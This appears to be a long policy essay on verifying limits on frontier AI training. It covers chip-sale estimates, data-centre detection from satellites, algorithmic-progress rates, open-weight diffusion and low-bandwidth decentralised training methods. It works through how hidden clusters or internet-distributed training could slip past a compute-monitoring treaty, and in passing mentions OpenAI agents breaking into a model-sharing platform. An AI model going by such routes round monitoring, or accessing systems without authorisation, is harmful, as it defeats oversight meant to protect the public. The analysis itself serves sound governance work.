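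Nvidia tells investors that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks these estimates against the customers' capital spending. The analysts estimated that Meta provided about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was spending far more on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. It also adds 3 to 6 per cent to the biggest customers' chip counts because their discounts get them more chips per dollar.

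CoreWeave discloses enough about its business to check the researchers' estimate of its chip holdings. At typical rental prices and usage, those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

Few other owners allow such a check. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The dataset covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that have gone out of use. Smuggled chips are estimated separately and even more roughly.

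The count also includes chips as soon as their maker books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The remaining fifth to two-fifths of the world's AI computing power was therefore in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished buildings, where an inspector of working data centres would not have seen it.

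### Owners and users

Some of the leading AI developers own very little hardware. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates AI chip use by five leading developers in December 2025, for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
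|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates OpenAI's chip count from the company's disclosed electrical capacity for computing, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its estimates for Google and Meta have wide ranges because neither company discloses how much of its hardware goes to its AI laboratories. It does not yet cover Chinese developers.

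The best estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 per cent of the world's running AI compute if 16 million were running, and 51 per cent if 12 million were. In May, Epoch AI had concluded from similar figures that the five probably had less than half. The rest of the compute is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models, serve smaller AI companies and do scientific work, among other things.

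If inspectors watched only the five developers, they would miss between 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents, many of which their owners could reassign to a training run. Watching the owners instead would cover much more hardware with about as many visits. But a cloud company may know little about what its customers compute. For example, SpaceXAI rents its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, so an inspector there would need Anthropic's cooperation, or some technical means of examining its work, to learn what the chips were doing.

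The gap between owners and leading developers may narrow. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their combined fleet grows a third faster each year than the world's. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Inspectors could then cover most AI compute by watching two developers, but only if both companies could keep paying for that growth.

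### Countries

Customs records and production data show where chips end up, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is higher than in the ownership data, partly because those data leave out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points by the middle estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by electricity and puts China's share higher, at about 11 per cent, probably because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work.

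The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat cluster data for China as a lower bound, because little information about its computing infrastructure is public.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 82 per cent of AI compute by location. Out of a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 18 per cent would be 3.6 million, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. American companies own part of this hardware and might have to obey American rules abroad, but the host governments would control physical access to the data centres.

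### The factories

Concentration is greatest where the chips are made. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI tracks three inputs that limit how many chips the industry can produce. TSMC supplies two of them, silicon wafers carrying its most advanced circuits and a packaging process that joins processors to their memory. The third is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC also needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

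Huawei's experience suggests that a second supply chain is hard to build, even with the backing of a large state. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In a more detailed analysis, Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei obtained an extra supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, ten times as large as its domestic supply, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, because its chips do less computing per unit of memory.

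The full supply chain extends well beyond these few companies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide it into 137 elements and find that companies often have their headquarters and factories in different countries. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. They warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives a government control. A regime would not need to control all 137 elements, because chips cannot be finished without the scarcest ones. But it would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate, so an agreement between only the United States and China would be harder to enforce at the factory.

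Factory inspections miss chips already sold, but those chips soon make up a small share of the world's AI compute if production keeps growing quickly. The stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a register that listed only new chips from the start of that year would have covered about two-thirds of the stock by the end of it. But if a treaty also capped chip production, old chips would remain a large share of the total for years, and inspectors would have to trace them through sales records and visits to their owners.

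### Finding a data centre from above

Chips in use are easiest to find in large data centres. Epoch AI ranked these as the five largest known AI data centres by power at the end of November 2026. The power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent.

| Data centre | Owner of the chips | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
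| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Together the five sites hold nearly a quarter as much computing power as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be larger, reaching about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

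Epoch AI finds these data centres mostly from public sources. Its researchers search satellite pictures for rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory seldom has all three. In one case, a news report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, and the researchers knew only that they were in Madison County. They searched pictures of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana.

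The researchers also use these pictures to estimate a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The cooling water flow given in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Permits and grid operators' reports fill many of the gaps. In the United States, backup generators normally need air-quality permits, which state the number of generators and the power each supplies. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the American Midwest, has reported large new customers. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, but satellites can photograph sites anywhere. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite pictures, company statements and other evidence to put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000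 H100-equivalents.

The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks held an estimated 46 per cent of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Level 2 inspectors could visit 99 sites in a few months, which supports the defenders' claim that control need not affect ordinary people. Nobody has a comparable list of the sites that hold the rest. Many of them may be below 100 megawatts, a size that Epoch AI says it often misses.

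Some large data centres are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips, or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

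### The missing 1 per cent

Suppose that a regime had accounted for 99 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The missing 1 per cent would be 200,000. At the 16-bit precision long common in AI training, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at most. Assume that a real run gets 40 per cent of that and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

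This is about 70 times the example threshold of 10^25 FLOP given earlier. The estimate may be too low, since Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would give about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A regime that missed only one chip in a hundred could therefore still leave enough for a very large run.

However, somebody would have to gather the chips in one place, and Google's Omaha site shows what that place would look like. In September 2026 it held about 199,000 H100-equivalents, drew up to 237 megawatts for its computing equipment and had cost about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Researchers who had no right to enter the site have located it and estimated its size. A secret site with older or less efficient chips would be even easier to notice because it would need more power. At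 the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, 200,000 H100-equivalents would need about 420 megawatts.

The newest chips make a secret site easier to hide. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same computing power would need about 170 megawatts, and a site of just under 100 megawatts, which outside researchers often miss, could hold almost 120,000 H100-equivalents. Over 100 days, those could do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A government can detect more than a research institute because it can demand electricity records and send inspectors. But if the government owned the secret site, foreign inspectors might have little besides satellite pictures and their own intelligence services to rely on.

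If the missing chips were instead scattered among thousands of small owners, no owner could attempt a run of this size alone. Whether they could do it together depends on how well training works over the internet. The location of the missing chips therefore matters as much as their number, since two hundred thousand chips in one hidden building are much more dangerous than the same number spread over a thousand university laboratories.

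A regime would also have trouble establishing that it had reached 99 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That is a range of 1.4 million for one company's stock of one family of chips, seven times the missing 200,000. Such outside estimates can show that a few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, but inspectors would need the owners' records and a way to check them against the machines to find a missing 1 per cent.

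The missing 1 per cent also grows with the world's stock. If that stock rose 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with quarterly sales, 1 per cent would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

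## Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

The capability of the AI that a hidden stock of chips can produce depends on its owner's methods as well as the size of the stock. Estimates of how fast those methods improve range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. If a regime lost track of a 16-chip cluster, it would be more than five years at the low estimate, or about eighteen months at the high one, before the cluster could train a model that matches a typical leading model of 2026.

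### Separating better methods from more chips

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. This factor is hard to estimate because developers improve their methods and buy more chips at the same time, so a model's higher score may come from either.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, treats that paper as the standard reference.

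Models now gain a good deal of ability in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability. A study of pre-training alone would find almost no progress between them. The threefold figure therefore describes past progress in pre-training, and is probably too low for the whole training process today.

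Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at finished models instead. Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before every new model passes them, so the researchers first had to put old and new models on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

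Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which gave every model a value of C. They then related ability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

The number k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer had built with the same recipe, so that only the compute varied, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly 6, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

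The estimate of k is weak because Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The first two families imply progress of five- and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and nobody knows why. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods, which are often not the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

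### Catching up with a model that already exists

MIRI's analysis does not use k. It takes a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests, and for each score lists the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to those models gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. A weighted average of the slopes is 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

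Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba can be used to check these estimates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and got better results with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent to about fortyfold a year.

Other parts of the data look much stranger. The slope implies that the compute needed falls almost 30,000-fold a year for models that score at least 45, but only about twofold for those that score at least 50. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI used an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same mark with far less compute, by outside estimates. The difference reflects Grok 3's wasteful use of compute rather than a tenfold improvement in AI methods within a week.

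One critic argued that two such models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought that a method whose results vary so widely could not give a reliable precise number, which seems right. Even the median may be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and newer models often "reason" at length before answering, which reduces the training compute needed by using more at inference. Still, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. For one level of ability, the critic expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year and the author expected 20-fold, so they disagreed less than it first appeared.

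Catching up is easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while MIRI included them. That choice does not explain the gap between six and sixteen, since Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included such models. The higher figure fits better if the worry is that small groups will reproduce a model some company has already built. But if a halt works and nobody has built AGI, a secret project has no AGI to learn from, and its progress should be closer to the lower figure.

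### Claude and the 10^26 line

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026).

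At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, about 29,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The missing 1 per cent of the world's chips could therefore train seven models at once, each using 10^26 FLOP.

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model, though. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, and some of that compute went into finding methods that reduced what the final runs needed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Someone with 29,000 hidden chips could match a 2026 Claude model only with methods about as good as Anthropic's, which the company does not publish. The figure is therefore a guide to what someone would need if they had stolen those methods or knew enough to imitate them.

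Proposed legal thresholds for training compute have already fallen. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models. His example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, which a rule based on that threshold alone did not cover. Anthropic had backed 10^26 as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. When a draft federal bill with the lower figure became public in October, the technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 H100s for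 a year, which is within reach of a well-funded start-up. A rule that also depended on company size, as McCandlish's wording suggests, would spare most start-ups for now, but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, assuming that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails once unwatched clusters are large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more than 10^26, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. A third commenter concluded only that secret projects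 are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

### The shrinking threshold

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models not far behind the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

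At 40 per cent utilisation, those 16 chips would do this much in a year of 31.6 million seconds:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,600,000 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The owner of a legal, unwatched cluster would therefore pass the lower threshold, at which a run needs approval, after about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 would take five years. But suppose that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor r each year. If a model needs R FLOP with today's methods and the owner's hardware can do H FLOP in a year, the model comes within reach after

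ln(R ÷ H) ÷ ln r years.

For the 16 chips, R ÷ H is about 5, so the wait is 1.5 years if progress is threefold a year and 0.9 years if it is sixfold. The training run then takes another year, for a total of 2.5 or 1.9 years, compared with about five years for a run started immediately.

The compute needed takes longer to fall to what a home computer can supply. If its graphics processor can sustain 10^14 operations a second, a quarter of what each H100 manages in the example, it does about 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP requires 317 times as much. The requirement would fall to that level in 5.2 years if it dropped threefold a year, and in 3.2 years if it dropped sixfold. The table adds MIRI's two figures and a second target of 10^26 FLOP, which most Claude models of 2026 did not exceed.

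| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s, 10^24 model | Home processor, 10^24 model | 16 H100s, 10^26 model | Home processor, 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 5.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 16-fold | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A regulator could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters as fast as methods improve. At threefold progress, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. It would drop below a single chip in the third year and reach the home processor before the end of the fourth, so enforcement would move from owners of small clusters (monitoring level 3) to owners of home computers (level 5). At sixfold progress, this would take a little over two years.

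The calculation leaves out improvements in hardware, which would shorten these times, although a treaty restricting chip production could slow those improvements. It also assumes that the owner knows the best available methods and that they work as well on one processor as on ten thousand.

### Large owners improve as well

Owners of large clusters can use better methods too. Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how far behind a small owner would be. If two developers use the same methods, their models differ in ability by k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their compute. A 10^26 FLOP run uses about 500 times the compute that 16 H100s provide in a year, so the difference is 0.168 × 6.2, or about 1.04 units. The most capable models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so the small cluster would be about two years behind the frontier, and the home processor a little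 over three.

If governments only slowed the leading companies, defenders would have about two years to use the best AI to fix software flaws or prepare for other misuse before small groups had anything comparable.

A halt removes this protection to the extent that large companies comply, because they stop improving their models while anyone who evades it keeps improving theirs. On Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. The hidden cluster starts 1.04 units behind, so it would catch up with the halted companies in about three and a half years, the time the table gives for sixfold progress.

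The danger once the cluster catches up depends on how dangerous models were when the halt began. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training reaches a dangerous level, and they chose 10^24 FLOP to be cautious. People have been using models trained with several times that amount since 2025 without a catastrophe, so the first two columns of the table show how fast the requirement falls, not when a disaster would happen. Each factor of ten in training compute between today's models and dangerous ones adds 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, or 1.3 years at sixfold. If AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, 16 H100s would need nearly ten years to come within range at threefold progress and about six at sixfold. Governments could do a great deal of safety research in ten years, but they could also lose interest in the treaty.

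### Whether limits on compute would slow the research

The table is also based on the assumption that methods would keep improving as fast during a halt as before it. A limit on compute might slow that progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. To examine this, Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about an indefinite pause) listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was (Barnett 2025, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*).

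About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on total compute set at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap on hardware equivalent to eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were quicker ways of doing the same arithmetic. Developing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, counting every experiment in the 2017 paper. One H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat those experiments in 28 hours.

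Peter Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which is one reason his institute's draft treaty would also restrict research. But his method undercounts the compute used in research, because published papers omit most failed experiments and often leave others to test whether an idea still works in a large model. DeepSeek and Meta could choose among hundreds of published ideas partly because somebody had spent a lot of compute finding out which ones were worth using. His sample also excludes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and everything after pre-training. However, researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully, so the compute they used in the past may be more than they needed.

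Among improvements that took significant computation for experiments, the amount used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, Barnett expects a typical one in 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP in total, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A group limited to 16 chips would struggle to do such work, so that limit might stop many ideas in 2028, though it would have stopped few in 2017.

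Some ideas also work only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If much of the progress is like this, small clusters benefit less than the headline rates suggest, and their owners may discard a good idea because it does nothing in a small test. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check for this effect. This scale dependence is the best technical reason to think that the times in the table are too short.

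These times may be too long, mainly because AI now does part of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's own systems speed up its work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably passed a threshold it set for itself, progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and every time in the first row of the table would halve. A halt would remove some of this help, since inspectors could stop large data centres from running thousands of AI systems as researchers, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

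### Downloading instead of training

Small owners don't have to wait for training to become cheap if somebody else trains a strong model and publishes it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

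These delays may be underestimates, because companies often have better models than the ones they sell, and tuning a model to the tests can inflate its scores. But even a one-year delay would be shorter than any of the waits for a 10^26 model in the table. Under present policy, ordinary users can therefore download a model with a new ability long before they could train one at home. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

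The best of these models are hard to run at home, mostly because they need so much memory. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter used, or 110 billion in total, and the home processor in the example could do that hundreds of times a second if it had the whole model in memory. But even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 550 gigabytes. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take 18 of them.

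Smaller models fit easily on home computers. At the same compression, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 15 gigabytes and gpt-oss-120B about 60. A desktop computer with plenty of ordinary memory can hold gpt-oss-120B, though the model will run more slowly. Home users are therefore limited to models well below the best open-weight ones, but these smaller models also improve as methods do.

The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, more than twice what Ergo needs. A small firm or a criminal group with half a million dollars could run a model six months behind the frontier without exceeding the limit on cluster size. It could also train the model further. Starting from a downloaded model would let it skip pre-training, the most expensive stage, and the three Claude Sonnet models show how much a developer can gain after that stage. It would not have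 everything the original developer had, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data.

Deleting downloaded copies would require searching private disks, which is level 5 monitoring, and any missed copy could spread again within hours. A halt would stop new releases but leave earlier ones in circulation, so a later halt would leave small owners with more capable models.

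## Experiments in training models over the internet

A thousand owners with 16 H100s each would have 16,000 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation could do about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than half the amount of training compute that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below. This assumes the chips would work together as well as chips in one building. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that with the usual way of training, but since 2023 researchers have developed methods that need much less communication.

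### Why training chips sit side by side

The usual way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the training text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The machines average their gradients and apply the result, which keeps all the copies identical. Then they start on the next batch. In a data centre, special cables carry 100 billion bits a second or more between machines, so each exchange is quick.

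Over home connections, each exchange could take days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3. At 32 bits per entry, its gradient comes to about 21 trillion bits. Each machine has to send that much and receive as much back, which takes about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits a second. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 exchanges:

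235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine train its own copy for many steps before it exchanges anything. Suppose θ is the shared model and θ_r is participant r's version after those local steps. The next shared model is then

θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θ_r),

where α sets how far to move. If α is 1, the new model is just the average of everyone's versions. All the participants then start again from the new model.

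*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates how much time this saves. If a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60, machines that exchange after every step spend 6 per cent of their time computing, while machines that exchange every 500 steps spend 97 per cent.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them is not equivalent to training a single model. DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss of quality with 500 local steps, according to Epoch AI, but the loss grows with the number of participants. In a later experiment, going from one participant to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to match its results. This estimate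 extrapolates far beyond what anyone has tested. It may be too pessimistic, because the same research found that the method works better on larger models and sometimes beats ordinary training, as Kryś and colleagues point out.

### Sending smaller updates

Participants can also compress what they send, by storing each correction in fewer bits or by leaving out the small ones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) did both with a method called SparseLoCo, which divides most of the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block 146-fold, from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The participants also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic fell about 4,400-fold. Cutting the traffic in Epoch AI's example by the same factor would reduce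 the 5,000 years to a little over one year.

Each participant keeps a running total of the corrections it has not sent and adds most of it to the next round, so small corrections are eventually sent. In small experiments, models trained with SparseLoCo did slightly better on tests than models trained in the ordinary way on the same data. Harsher compression is riskier. Some researchers have cut each correction to a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown that this works at scale.

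Developers can also send one part of the model while training continues on the rest, so that the chips wait less. Combining this with local steps and 4-bit corrections reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. Epoch AI expects some of these methods to fail when developers combine them in much larger runs, but thinks there are enough methods that slow connections will not limit the size of runs any time soon.

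### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Anyone could help train the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, but not with a home computer, because each participant needed at least eight B200s, data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced after the H100. Eight B200s rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

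The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes some text and passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin explains how the company Pluralis did this with a model of 7.5 billion parameters. The results passed between layers came to 67 megabytes for one piece of text, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 million bits a second. Sending results through all 32 layers would take nearly three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes through the model. Pluralis redesigned the model so that these results always fit a much more compact form, which cut the time for each transfer from 5 seconds to 0.05.

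This redesign seems to reduce quality only slightly. Pluralis reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with the redesign performed about as well as one with a standard design, and that the 7.5-billion-parameter model's errors fell about as fast as in a comparison run on ordinary connected hardware. Reliability was a bigger problem. Early versions recovered slowly from sudden jumps in error until the engineers changed the model's internal scaling. During the public run, machines dropped out so often that some could average their corrections with only a tenth of their partners. The software still let training continue, and it regularly averaged some of the parameters to reduce the differences between the copies.

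Larger models should suit this method better. As a model's layers get wider, computation grows with the square of the width, but traffic between the machines grows only in proportion to the width, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than pre-training. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, and participants need to send back only the written attempts and their scores. They also need less memory than they would for pre-training. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1.

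Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines generated the attempts used to further train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that adjusted the weights, and they used a slightly outdated copy of the model so that they did not have to wait for each update. The run showed that the method works mechanically, but INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues do not know whether this was caused by the decentralised training or by a general weakness in this kind of reinforcement learning.

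### The largest runs

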